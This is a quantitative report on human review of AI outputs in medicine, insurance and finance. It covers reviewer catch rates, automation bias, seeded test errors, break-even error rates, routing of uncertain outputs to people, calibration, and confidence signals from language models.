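Time pressure is a plausible reason reviewers miss errors, though these experiments provide little direct evidence on it. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a drafted note, or about 13 notes an hour. A reviewer who has to clear 40 an hour can't check each one as thoroughly. But participants in the heart-sound trial could replay each recording as often as they liked and still missed many errors, so more time alone would not have been enough for them.

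Fluent text may also make readers less alert to errors, because a language model writes just as smoothly when it is wrong. NEJM Clinician calls this the "fluency trap". *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the idea as plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. The radiologists in the mammography study deferred to a category presented without any prose, so automation bias can occur without fluent text, though fluent text may make it worse.

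A reviewer can appear ineffective because the interface concealed the evidence needed for a judgement (Jarmak, 2026, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*). For example, a nurse at an insurer who reads an AI summary without the underlying records can't tell that it left out an earlier failed treatment. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its outputs get harder to verify. In such cases, a low catch rate is partly due to the software, and retraining the reviewers won't fix it.

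### Rare errors and better AI

Reviewers also miss errors because errors are rare, and this problem grows as AI improves. Psychologists have studied it by asking people to look for a target among similar objects in images. In the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, as described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

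People who rarely find a target may miss more of them because they stop searching sooner or want stronger evidence before calling something a target, according to Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 members of the public. Becker and colleagues cite studies that also found the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners. The targets these professionals look for appear in well under 1% of cases, according to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*.

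In the experiments on AI advice, at least 22% of outputs were wrong. Reviewers of a live system with an error rate of 5% or 1% may therefore do worse than the participants. They may also do better, since a real patient gives them more reason to be careful than a simulated one. The rare-target experiments mostly used letters and images, so it is uncertain how strongly the effect applies to someone checking a contract.

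Suppose a new version of the AI in the running example makes 100 errors in 10,000 outputs instead of 500. If reviewers still caught 60%, they would miss 40. If they caught only 40% because errors were rarer, they would miss 60. That is still fewer than the 200 they missed before, so the better AI is worth having. But the reviewers would then correct one error in every 250 checks, down from one in 33, and an organisation still using the old catch rate would overestimate the number of errors they catch by half.

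### Measuring the catch rate with seeded errors

Because the catch rate can change with every new version of the AI, an organisation needs a way to keep measuring it in live work. Airports measure their screeners' catch rate with threat image projection, software that inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. When the screener spots it, the system reveals that it was a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that at many airports, under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. Screeners at the European airport in the study detected 88% of the projected threats.

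A hospital or insurer can similarly mix deliberate errors, unmarked and at random, into the outputs that reviewers check. The system records whether the reviewer corrects each error and must block any left uncorrected, because a deliberate overdose could otherwise reach a patient.

A usable estimate requires a fair number of seeded errors. If reviewers catch 60 out of 100, the true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%. The organisation would need about 100 more to get an equally precise figure for dangerous errors alone, or for one reviewer.

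Even a large sample can mislead if the seeded errors don't resemble real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 projected threats. After correcting for having oversampled missed threats, they found that 34% had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. If screeners can recognise a test by its appearance, their hit rate will overstate how well they detect real threats. They may also start looking for signs of a test instead of threats.

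Past AI errors are more realistic seeds than invented ones, but the organisation knows only about those that somebody noticed. Seeds drawn from these will include too many easy errors, so the measured catch rate will be too high.

Seeding also changes the catch rate it measures, because it makes errors less rare. Becker and colleagues asked students to search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. For one group, they then mixed 50 extra displays into the 250 ordinary ones. Each extra display had a T and was followed by feedback, and together they raised the share of displays with a T to 25%. The students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays than they had without the extra ones. Similarly, an insurer whose AI makes 50 errors in 10,000 outputs would triple the number of errors its reviewers see by adding 100 seeds. The catch rate it measured would apply only while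 it kept seeding.

Seeding therefore improves detection as well as measuring it, but the improvement appears to be narrow. In a second experiment, the students searched for both a T and an O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the extra displays. If a hospital seeds only wrong doses, its reviewers may get better at finding wrong doses but not overlooked allergies.

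### Remedies for weak review

Making reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's, a common proposal, did not help in the heart-sound trial. In the last block, participants who answered first caught 52% of the errors, against 65% for those who saw the AI's advice first. The answer-first group's unaided answers had been more accurate than their final ones, so on balance they gave up right answers for wrong ones. They let go of their first opinions too easily, whereas Schoeffer and colleagues had worried that people would cling to them.

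Showing reviewers the AI's reasons can help them catch errors, but the evidence is mixed. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared different forms of explanation in radiology cases and found that explaining the reasoning behind a diagnosis helped doctors identify and correct errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. An explanation is also AI output and can be as wrong as the answer it supports. Reviewers can check the answer independently if they are shown its source, such as the page of the medical record that a summary relies on. But the teachers in the grading experiment had the equivalent of a source in front of them and still left harsh marks too low, so access to the evidence does not guarantee that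 people will act on it.

General warnings seem to do little. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a guide for sonographers, cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong AI advice even after being told the system was unreliable. A warning about a particular case may work better. In comments to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch proposed a similar measure, which is to show users the probability of each AI output.

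*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a case-by-case warning on 72 doctors with AI training. The doctors assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The rating was an average of ratings from three language models of different families. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

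This is the most promising result among the remedies, but the trial tested the cues together, so its results don't show which of them helped. The researchers also planted the errors themselves, so there was no particular reason for the three rating models to make the same ones. In live use, the rating models may make the same mistake as the AI they rate, and the reviewer would then see a green light beside a wrong answer.

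Researchers have had little success getting people to search more thoroughly for rare targets. Becker and colleagues list several methods that failed, including forced delays and live feedback on which parts of the image a person had not yet looked at. In one experiment, people had to pick the item most like the target instead of saying whether a target was there, and they no longer missed more targets when targets were rare. But they also picked something every time there was no target. When other researchers added a second step, asking people whether the item they had picked was a target, the extra misses returned.

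Double review has a mixed record. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which adding a second searcher reduced the rare-target effect and another in which it didn't. Two reviewers of an AI output may well miss the same errors if they see the same suggestion and lack the same evidence. Even if their mistakes were unrelated, the gain could be small. In the running example, a second reviewer who caught 60% of the 200 errors that the first one missed would leave 80. But if either reviewer can override the AI, together they would wrongly override about 189 correct outputs, up from 95 with one reviewer. Another 10,000 checks would therefore reduce wrong decisions by about 26, from 295 to 269.

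## When the AI is more accurate than the reviewer

A second reviewer adds little in the running example because each extra check can also spoil a correct output. The first reviewer has the same problem as the AI improves, because there are fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs to spoil. Eventually, review does more harm than good.

### The break-even error rate

Each randomly chosen check removes ec − (1 − e)f errors on average, so review reduces errors only if

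ec > (1 − e)f

Adding ef to both sides gives e(c + f) > f, so the AI error rate has to be higher than

break-even rate = f / (c + f)

With a catch rate of 60% and a false override rate of 1%, the break-even error rate is 0.01 / 0.61, or 1.6%. An AI with that error rate makes about 164 errors in 10,000 outputs, and reviewers correct 98 of them while introducing 98 new ones. If a better version makes 100 errors and reviewers check every output, they correct 60 errors and introduce 99. That leaves 139 wrong decisions, compared with 100 from the AI alone.

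The false override rate has a large effect because it applies to nearly all the outputs. If it were 3%, the break-even rate would be 4.8%, and reviewing the original AI, with its 5% error rate, would remove only 15 errors per 10,000 outputs. The rough figures from the heart-sound trial imply a break-even rate of 15% to 27%.

If a reviewer decides every yes-or-no case from scratch and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, review should stop once the AI is more accurate than they are. A reviewer of this kind who is wrong 10% of the time corrects 90% of the AI's errors but spoils 10% of its correct outputs, so review helps only if the AI is wrong more than 10% of the time. A reviewer who steps in only when sure catches fewer errors but spoils far fewer correct outputs, so they can improve on an AI that is more accurate than they are.

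An organisation that knows its AI's error rate can sometimes tell from the acceptance rate that review is doing harm. Schoeffer and colleagues show that if an AI gets 90% of yes-or-no decisions right, reviewers who accept fewer than 80% of its outputs must do worse than the AI alone. Only 10% of the outputs are wrong, so more than half of these reviewers' overrides must replace a correct answer with a wrong one. For the AI in the running example, the limit is an acceptance rate of 90%. If the rate is above the limit, the organisation can't tell from it whether review helps or harms.

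### Weighting errors by harm

These calculations count a missed error and a false override as equally bad. If a missed error is k times as bad, review reduces harm when kec > (1 − e)f, and the break-even value of e becomes f / (kc + f).

Suppose software gives patients the all-clear for cancer, and missing a cancer is 20 times as bad as ordering an unnecessary follow-up scan. The break-even rate then falls from 1.6% to about 0.08%, or eight errors in 10,000 outputs. At that rate, reviewers catch about five missed cancers and order about 100 unnecessary scans for every 10,000 outputs, so the two harms balance.

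The weight changes when the output is a cancer finding, because wrongly overriding it causes a missed cancer and wrongly accepting it causes a needless scan. This makes k one-twentieth and the break-even rate 25%. With the same reviewers and stakes, a hospital could have good reason to check every all-clear from software that is wrong 1% of the time, but send its positive findings straight to a follow-up scan unless more than a quarter of them were false alarms.

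| Catch rate (c) | False override rate (f) | Harm of a missed error compared with a false override (k) | Break-even AI error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1% | the same | 1.6% |
| 40% | 1% | the same | 2.4% |
| 60% | 3% | the same | 4.8% |
| 60% | 1% | 20 times | 0.08% |
| 60% | 1% | one-twentieth | 25% |

Experts may not choose the same k that patients would. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) used the recommendations of 227 radiologists to infer how they weighed false alarms against missed conditions. The median radiologist treated a false alarm as half as bad as a missed condition, which puts k at 2. The break-even rate for an all-clear is then 0.8%, so an AI with an error rate of 0.5% would need review if k were 20 but not if it were 2.

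Review that passes this test may still cost too much. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that a radiologist's time costs about $10 per patient. At that price, full review in the running example costs about $490 for each net error removed, which is worth paying to prevent a missed cancer but not a $50 overpayment.

### Experiments on people working with AI

The formula predicts that people will worsen the results of an AI that is already good, and early experiments found this on average. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone when the AI was the better of the two, and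 0.46 better than people alone when people were better. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision, as a reviewer does.

In one of these experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. Participants spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI's help. For every 100 reviews, they must have changed four more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Participants classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, 17 percentage points more than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

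The AI systems in these experiments are now old, so the sizes of the effects are weak evidence about current systems. But AI now outperforms people at more tasks, and in these experiments people made results worse when the AI was better than they were.

Berger, Burton and colleagues argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (2025) that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. Participants typically did 30 trials in one session, with no practice, and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions where participants got feedback on their answers. In those conditions, people working with the AI tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone. Without feedback they tended to do worse, though neither average difference was clearly distinguishable from zero. They did clearly worse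 when they saw the AI's explanations but got no feedback.

No study in the set varied feedback at random, so something else may explain the difference. Still, many real reviewers, like the participants without feedback, are not told which of their overrides were mistakes. An organisation that runs blind second readings could pass the results on to its reviewers.

### Giving each case to the AI or to a person

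In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists assessed chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. They saw some images alone, some with an AI's probability for each condition, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The reference standard was the average opinion of five chest specialists who had the image and the history. By that standard, the AI, which had only the image, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

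When the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, they moved their own estimates towards them but didn't become more accurate on average. Their accuracy improved when the AI gave a condition a very low probability and fell when the probability was intermediate. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight compared with their own, and they treated it as independent evidence although both estimates drew on the same image. For example, a radiologist who suspects pneumonia from a faint shadow might take a 40% probability from the AI as confirmation, even though it was based on the same shadow.

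The researchers then calculated who should decide each case, using airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, as their main example. If a missed case costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost everything. Radiologists should be involved in more cases as that cost rises, but in only 51% even when a miss is extremely costly, and in most of those they should not see the AI's estimate. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's estimate with their own judgment, many more cases should go to a radiologist with the AI's help.

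This evidence counts only against having a person check the AI's answer, because people were still valuable when they decided difficult cases themselves. It comes from a 2019 image classifier, and Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether it applies to generative AI.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an experiment in which about 1,500 members of the public judged whether statements were true. Participants could search the web and saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. They were right 73.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone. When the AI put the probability at 50%, participants were right 62% of the time, so they improved on its answer. When it was confident, they would have been more accurate if they had followed it.

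From these results, the researchers predicted an accuracy of 75.1% if the AI decided the confident cases alone and people decided the rest with its estimate shown to them. Hiding the estimate would lower this only to 74.8%. In a second experiment, every arrangement they tried had an accuracy within 1.6 percentage points of the prediction.

Participants went wrong mainly by overrating their own judgement. Of the statements they marked as certainly false, 29% were true. Telling reviewers how accurate the AI is may therefore help less than showing them their own mistakes.

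The researchers estimated that replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, would almost eliminate the accuracy gained over the AI alone by involving people, although the best arrangement would still send them some statements. Professional fact-checkers might have added more than these participants did.

Hospitals don't assign cases at random, so the evidence from them is harder to interpret. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists across more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced AI to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned when the AI was right, or simply become less willing to overrule it.

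When radiologists overrode the AI to diagnose a clot, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot on 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days. Some of the overrides were probably wrong. But treatment may have dissolved real clots by then, and patients who have a second scan may differ from those who don't.

### Hard cases in simulation

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which an AI system, MAI-DxO, was much more accurate than generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that MAI-DxO was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while physicians with reference materials were right on 36%. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO was right on 80% and physicians on 47%.

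A physician who always replaced the AI's diagnosis with their own would make the results far worse. A more selective reviewer could still help, but on the very hard cases they would have to correct wrong diagnoses at nearly five times the rate at which they overturned correct ones. Comparing the AI alone with physicians alone doesn't show whether they could do that, because it doesn't measure either rate.

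Simulated cases also leave out part of a doctor's work. A case written up for a journal contains what earlier doctors noticed and thought worth recording, but a doctor on a ward has to notice those things first. Real patients forget symptoms, or look much sicker than their test results suggest. A journal's hardest cases include few people without a serious illness, so they are a poor test for false alarms. A hospital would normally send such cases to specialists, who might do much better than generalists. These gaps make 83% a poor forecast of accuracy on a ward, but they don't show that a generalist's review would improve the AI's diagnoses.

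### What reviewers can still add

The strongest argument for keeping reviewers is that they may have information the AI lacks. In the radiology experiment, clinical history brought radiologists' estimates about 4% closer to the reference standard. The argument weakens once an organisation can give the AI the same information. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, tested 150 loan specialists on applications that contained no useful information beyond the AI's risk score. Dreyfuss and Hoong argue that this situation is becoming more common. Specialists who saw only whether the score was above 50% were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the exact score, but following the score would have been more accurate still.

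Missing information can justify involving a person in every case, because the AI's confidence doesn't show when a fact is missing. If a patient's refusal of blood transfusions isn't in the file, the AI can be confident and wrong. But involving a person helps only if that person has the missing fact, and a remote reviewer who reads the same file as the AI does not. If the organisation can predict which facts matter, it can ask for them on the intake form, which may be cheaper and more reliable than hoping a reviewer will think of them.

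Reviewers may also make different mistakes from the AI, so even a less accurate one can be useful. Suppose the AI is wrong in 500 of 10,000 yes-or-no cases, and a doctor working independently is wrong in 1,000. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in about 50 cases and they disagree in 1,400. A panel that settled every disagreement correctly would leave about 50 wrong decisions. If the doctor instead shared half of the AI's errors, the panel would leave 250.

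The full benefit requires the doctor to read all 10,000 cases without seeing the AI's answers, which doesn't happen in ordinary review. The errors may also become more alike as doctors learn with AI. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), 576 medical novices learned to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. AI help during training made them more accurate, but it led to more shared errors than AI help during the diagnostic task.

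Consulting people only where the AI is unsure requires less review. In the fact-checking experiment, it was about as accurate as the best statistical combination of the AI's and people's estimates for every statement. If the AI's confidence is a good guide to where it goes wrong, people may not need to check every output, even when they and the AI make different errors.

Finally, someone with real authority over the system must answer for its decisions. That doesn't require checking every output before release, although the law sometimes does. A hospital could make a named medical director answerable for the AI's error rate, which the director can influence, instead of asking a junior doctor to sign hundreds of outputs a day when their review doesn't improve them.

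## Choosing which outputs a person still sees

An organisation that wants people to check only the doubtful outputs needs a routing rule to find them. Under most such rules, software estimates each output's chance of being wrong, and the organisation sets a threshold, such as 5%. Outputs below the threshold take effect without review, and the rest go to a person. Researchers call this selective prediction, because the system decides some cases itself and abstains from the others.

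### The running example with routing

Reviewing a random 30% of the 10,000 outputs left about 438 wrong decisions. Suppose a routing rule instead picks the 30% with the highest scores, and these contain 80% of the errors. Reviewers then see 400 of the 500 errors. They correct 240, miss 160, and wrongly change 26 of the 2,600 correct outputs they check. The 7,000 outputs released without review contain the other 100 errors. The total is 286 wrong decisions, slightly fewer than full review leaves.

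| | Errors nobody checked | Errors reviewers missed | Correct outputs spoiled | Wrong decisions | Checks per net error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 30% | 350 | 60 | about 28 | about 438 | 49 |
| Routed 30% | 100 | 160 | 26 | 286 | 14 |
| Full review | 0 | 200 | 95 | 295 | 49 |

Routing does better than full review here because only 1.4% of the released outputs are wrong, which is below these reviewers' break-even rate of 1.6%. If they checked the released outputs too, they would correct 60 more errors but introduce errors into 69 more outputs that were correct.

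If g is the share of all errors that the rule sends to reviewers, then

residual error rate = e(1 − gc) + f(r − ge)

With random selection, g equals r and the formula becomes the one for random review. The more g exceeds r, the more the routing rule helps.

This calculation assumes that the catch rate stays at 60% although reviewers see a different mix of outputs. If the selected outputs are harder to judge and reviewers catch only 50% of the errors, 326 wrong decisions remain. Routing matches full review only if the catch rate stays above about 58%. The catch rate might also rise, since 13% of the reviewed outputs are wrong instead of 5%, and people tend to catch a larger share of errors when errors are common. At 70%, 246 wrong decisions would remain.

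### Ranking and calibration

A score is calibrated if it matches how often outputs are wrong, so about 10% of the outputs that score 10% should be wrong. Expected calibration error is a common measure of how far scores are from this. To calculate it, researchers group outputs into bands by score, measure the gap in each band between the average score and the actual error rate, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of outputs in each band.

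A well-calibrated score can still be useless for routing. Software that gave every output in the running example a score of 5% would be perfectly calibrated, but reviewers couldn't use the scores to decide which outputs to check. Software that scored every wrong output at 20% and every correct one at 10% would be badly calibrated but would separate them perfectly. As Chatrath and colleagues point out, a threshold works as long as the scores put the outputs in the right order. Calibration matters when an organisation calculates its threshold, for example from the break-even rate, because a score of 1.6% must then mean a 1.6% chance of error.

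The risk–coverage curve shows how well a score ranks outputs. It plots the error rate among released outputs against coverage, the share of outputs released. In the running example, the error rate is 5% when the organisation releases everything and 1.4% when it releases 70%. With a useless score, the curve would stay flat at 5%. Lonkar notes that the error rate may not always fall when the threshold becomes stricter, so an organisation has to measure the curve on its own cases.

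The curve helps explain why two AI agents with almost the same accuracy on clinical audits needed different amounts of review. Chatrath and colleagues routed cases by each agent's stated confidence. On the half of cases where it was most confident, Claude Sonnet 5 was right 83.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 was right 79.2% of the time. The less confident half therefore contained about 70% of Sonnet's errors and 62% of GPT-5.4's, compared with 50% expected in a random half. For both agents, confidence separated out the errors much less well than in the running example, where the riskiest 30% of outputs contain 80% of the errors. Across the 16 systems in the study, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well a system ranked its own answers.

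### Weighing the cost of a check

Under Chow's rule, which comes from early research on character recognition, the system should hand a case to a person, or "reject" it, when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of handing it over. If an error costs $1,000 and a check costs $10, a person should see every output with more than a 1% chance of being wrong.

Lonkar extends the calculation to reviewers who make mistakes. If 2% of outputs are still wrong after review and an error costs $1,000, each review costs $10 plus $20 in expected errors, and the threshold rises to 3%. If an error costs $100, the threshold is 12%. Review never saves money if an error costs no more than the check. A single threshold for all outputs is therefore rarely the best choice when some errors cost far more than others.

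Lonkar's rule assumes the same error rate after review for every output. Reviewers who see the AI's answer will probably leave more errors where there are more to miss. Allowing for this with the catch rate and false override rate, a check is worth making when

chance of being wrong > (f + s) / (c + f)

where s is the cost of a check divided by the cost of an error. This is the earlier break-even rate with the price of the check added, and it again treats a false override as being as costly as a missed error. With a catch rate of 60%, a false override rate of 1% and a $10 check, the threshold is 3.3% for a $1,000 error and 18% for a $100 error.

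Sending cases to reviewers can lower accuracy if the routing rule doesn't account for their mistakes. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), an environmental case study, simulated reviewers who replaced the AI's decision with their own. The AI alone was right 92.7% of the time. When the rule assumed perfect reviewers but they were right only 90% of the time, overall accuracy fell to 91.3%. Reviewers who were right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%. Reviewers had to be right more than 93% of the time to improve on the AI, because that was the AI's own accuracy on the cases the rule sent them. A rule that accounted for reviewers being right only 70% of the time sent them fewer cases, but overall accuracy was still only 84.2%.

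Many organisations have a fixed number of reviewers and can't check everything that passes the cost test. Lonkar chooses the threshold with the lowest combined cost of errors and review, subject to limits on critical errors and on the share of outputs or hours that reviewers can handle. If no threshold meets all the limits, the system isn't ready to work without full review. The organisation must not loosen the threshold after seeing the test results.

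When time is short, the outputs to check first are those where review saves the most per minute, and these aren't always the ones most likely to be wrong. Suppose an error on an invoice costs its full value and reviewers catch 60% of errors. Spending six minutes on a $50,000 invoice with a 2% chance of error saves $600 on average, or $100 a minute. Spending three minutes on a $500 invoice with a 20% chance of error saves $60, or $20 a minute. Both figures leave out false overrides. A rule that used only the chance of error would put the $500 invoice first.

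### Learning to defer

Chow's rule accounts only for where the AI is weak, while learning to defer also accounts for where the person is weak. According to *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026), the best rule hands a case to a person when the person is more likely than the AI to be right. Suppose the AI has a 70% chance of being right on each of two scans, and a radiologist has a 90% chance on the first and a 60% chance on the second. A rule based only on the AI's confidence treats the scans alike, while learning to defer sends the radiologist only the first.

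*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces the method to papers by Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020). Applying it requires more data than most review logs contain. *Enhancing diagnostic accuracy of medical AI systems via selective deferral to clinicians* explains that developers need the AI's predictions, clinicians' own diagnoses and the true diagnoses for the same images.

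CoDoC, an early medical example that Google DeepMind (2023) developed with Google Research, uses an AI's confidence score to choose between the AI's reading of an image and the clinicians'. On a large set of UK mammograms, it produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual two readers and an arbitrator, without missing more cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. In tuberculosis screening, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of the five commercial AI systems tested.

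The researchers calculated these results from past cases, using the diagnoses that clinicians had originally made as part of their ordinary caseload. Google DeepMind described the medical settings as hypothetical. Clinicians might perform differently if they received only the cases that CoDoC passes to them.

Later work on liver disease shows why the person's strengths matter. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* found that radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the AI at diagnosing early scarring. A system that chose between them reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92%.

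Learning to defer can fail when the AI and the person each have only part of the information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) constructs a task with four possible answers that depend on two facts. The AI has one fact and the person has the other, so neither can always find the answer alone. Handing the whole decision to the person loses the AI's information. In medicine, this might happen if the AI has processed thousands of pages of records and the doctor has examined the patient. The doctor then needs the AI's findings as well as the case, even though the findings could be misleading.

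### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

None of these methods guarantees how many errors the system will release. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2024, can do so under certain conditions. The organisation first collects a calibration set, a sample of outputs for which it has established the right answers. It then tries different thresholds and counts the wrong outputs in the set that each would release. With n outputs in the set and a limit of α, it chooses the most generous threshold for which

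(released errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the possibility that the next output is a released error. With 1,000 outputs and a limit of 1%, the threshold can release at most nine errors. In the running example, a sample of that size would contain about 50 errors, so the rule would have to send at least 41 of them to reviewers. The method then guarantees that the chance that the next output is both wrong and released is at most 1%.

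This limits released errors as a share of all outputs. If the rule releases 70% of outputs, up to 1.4% of those released can be wrong. If it releases only 10%, up to one in ten can be wrong. To limit the error rate among released outputs, an organisation needs a different method, such as the one in *LEC* (2025).

The guarantee also holds only on average across the calibration sets the organisation might have drawn. One unlucky sample can produce a threshold that lets too many wrong outputs skip review. Other methods limit that risk directly, but *LEC* describes them as often too cautious, which means people review more outputs than necessary.

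The guarantee depends above all on exchangeability, meaning that the calibration cases and the new cases could swap places without changing the probabilities. A hospital that calibrates on adults can't assume that the guarantee holds for children. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) suggests watching for such changes and recalculating the threshold when they become large. Recalculating doesn't require retraining the AI, but someone has to establish the right answers for a new sample. The guarantee also covers only the outputs that the system releases, so reviewers can still miss errors or introduce new ones in the rest.

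Simpler methods of choosing a threshold can also fail on new cases. In tests on financial documents, Ahuja set a threshold on half the cases to keep the remaining error rate within 1%, then applied it to the other half. For AI tools that cited sources and stated their confidence, reviewers had to check 49% of the output, and the error rate stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 set-ups. If the threshold had been chosen with hindsight, checking 40% would have seemed enough.

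Chatrath and colleagues found a larger problem in their clinical audits. When they chose thresholds that only just met the target on one half of the cases, 46% of those thresholds passed a strict statistical test on the other half. When they aimed five percentage points above the target, 95% passed. The test also raises the separate question of how many checked cases it takes to show that the released outputs are safe.

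### Cases that always go to a person

An organisation can also send certain cases to a person regardless of their score. The Medicare pilot, for example, requires a clinician to confirm every refusal. Fixed rules like this are useful when an error would be especially serious or when the score is known to be unreliable. They are also easier to explain to a patient or a court than a statistical model's score.

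Some fixed rules check whether an output is internally consistent. On a bank statement, each balance should equal the previous balance plus credits minus debits, after any adjustments. If one doesn't, the software can send the statement to a person even when the AI is confident. Lonkar warns that the AI may have read such a statement correctly, because the original document can contain a mistake.

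Lonkar also proposes hard limits on the error rates for critical details, such as amounts and account numbers. A system that exceeds any of these limits doesn't qualify for automatic processing, even if it reads descriptions perfectly.

In *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives*, Ali, Li and colleagues (2026) combined fixed rules with a confidence threshold. Their AI sorted notes about bone and joint problems, written in English, Hindi or Punjabi, into six categories. The system held a note for review if confidence was low, if the symptoms didn't support the category, or if there was a high risk that the AI had mishandled the language.

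On 5,000 notes, the AI alone was 71.5% accurate. The system released 72.3% of the notes, and 84.4% of those were right, so the 28% it held back contained about 60% of the errors. In the running example, reviewing the 30% of decisions that contained 60% of the errors would leave about 347 wrong decisions, far fewer than random review would leave but more than full review would. Nearly one in six of the released notes was still wrong, so these rules would not have made the system safe to use without further checks. Ali and colleagues didn't test how well clinicians would handle the notes held for review.

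### Confidence signals for language models

An image classifier usually produces a number that can serve as a score, but a language model produces text, so an organisation has to get a score in some other way.

The easiest way to choose which outputs a person checks is to ask the model how confident it is. In Ahuja's tests, reviewers had to check everything from a tool that stated no confidence, because they had no basis for skipping any of it. Asking for sources and a confidence rating cut the share they had to check to the 49% mentioned above. But for summaries of a long document, stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right from wrong statements.

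Many models also give the same few confidence ratings repeatedly. In the clinical audits, Gemini models gave a rating of 100% in up to 73% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different ratings, and Chatrath and colleagues found no threshold that met the target without sending every case to a person. The problem appears to be worse in small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that they often give nearly maximum confidence whether or not they are right.

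Another method is to ask the same question many times and see how often the answers agree. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics questions, with 50 attempts at each question in every test. Agreement was a weak guide to accuracy. At least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of tests on the science questions, but the most common answer was wrong in 48% of those tests. The figure was 28% for a smaller version of the model that reasoned step by step.

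GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and the questions were very hard, so the 48% figure is a poor guide to how often a current model would be wrong in routine work. A newer model could still learn a false rule, though, and it would then apply that rule every time and give answers that agree with each other.

Using different models doesn't fully solve this problem. In a smaller, exploratory check, Ding found that GPT models and two Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain.

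Ding also compared agreement between repeated answers with the model's stated confidence, and with its reply when asked how likely its answer was to be true. Agreement had the strongest relationship with accuracy, but the comparison used only 50 science questions, too few to establish that any signal was better than the others. Agreement requires many answers to each question, so the extra computation is hard to justify without a test on the organisation's own cases.

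A model can also check the finished answer, but a model checking its own answer may repeat its mistake. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) concludes that such self-checks are not a reliable general measure of confidence. It compared them with the probability the model assigned to its answer when writing it, which takes almost no extra computation to obtain where the software reveals it.

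In Ahuja's tests, having the tool check its work against the source reduced the share of outputs that needed review from 49% to 44%. But it took nearly twice as long, accuracy didn't improve, and the error rate stayed within the limit in 16 of 20 set-ups instead of 17. That one-set-up difference is too small to show that self-checking made routing less safe, but the benefit was also small.

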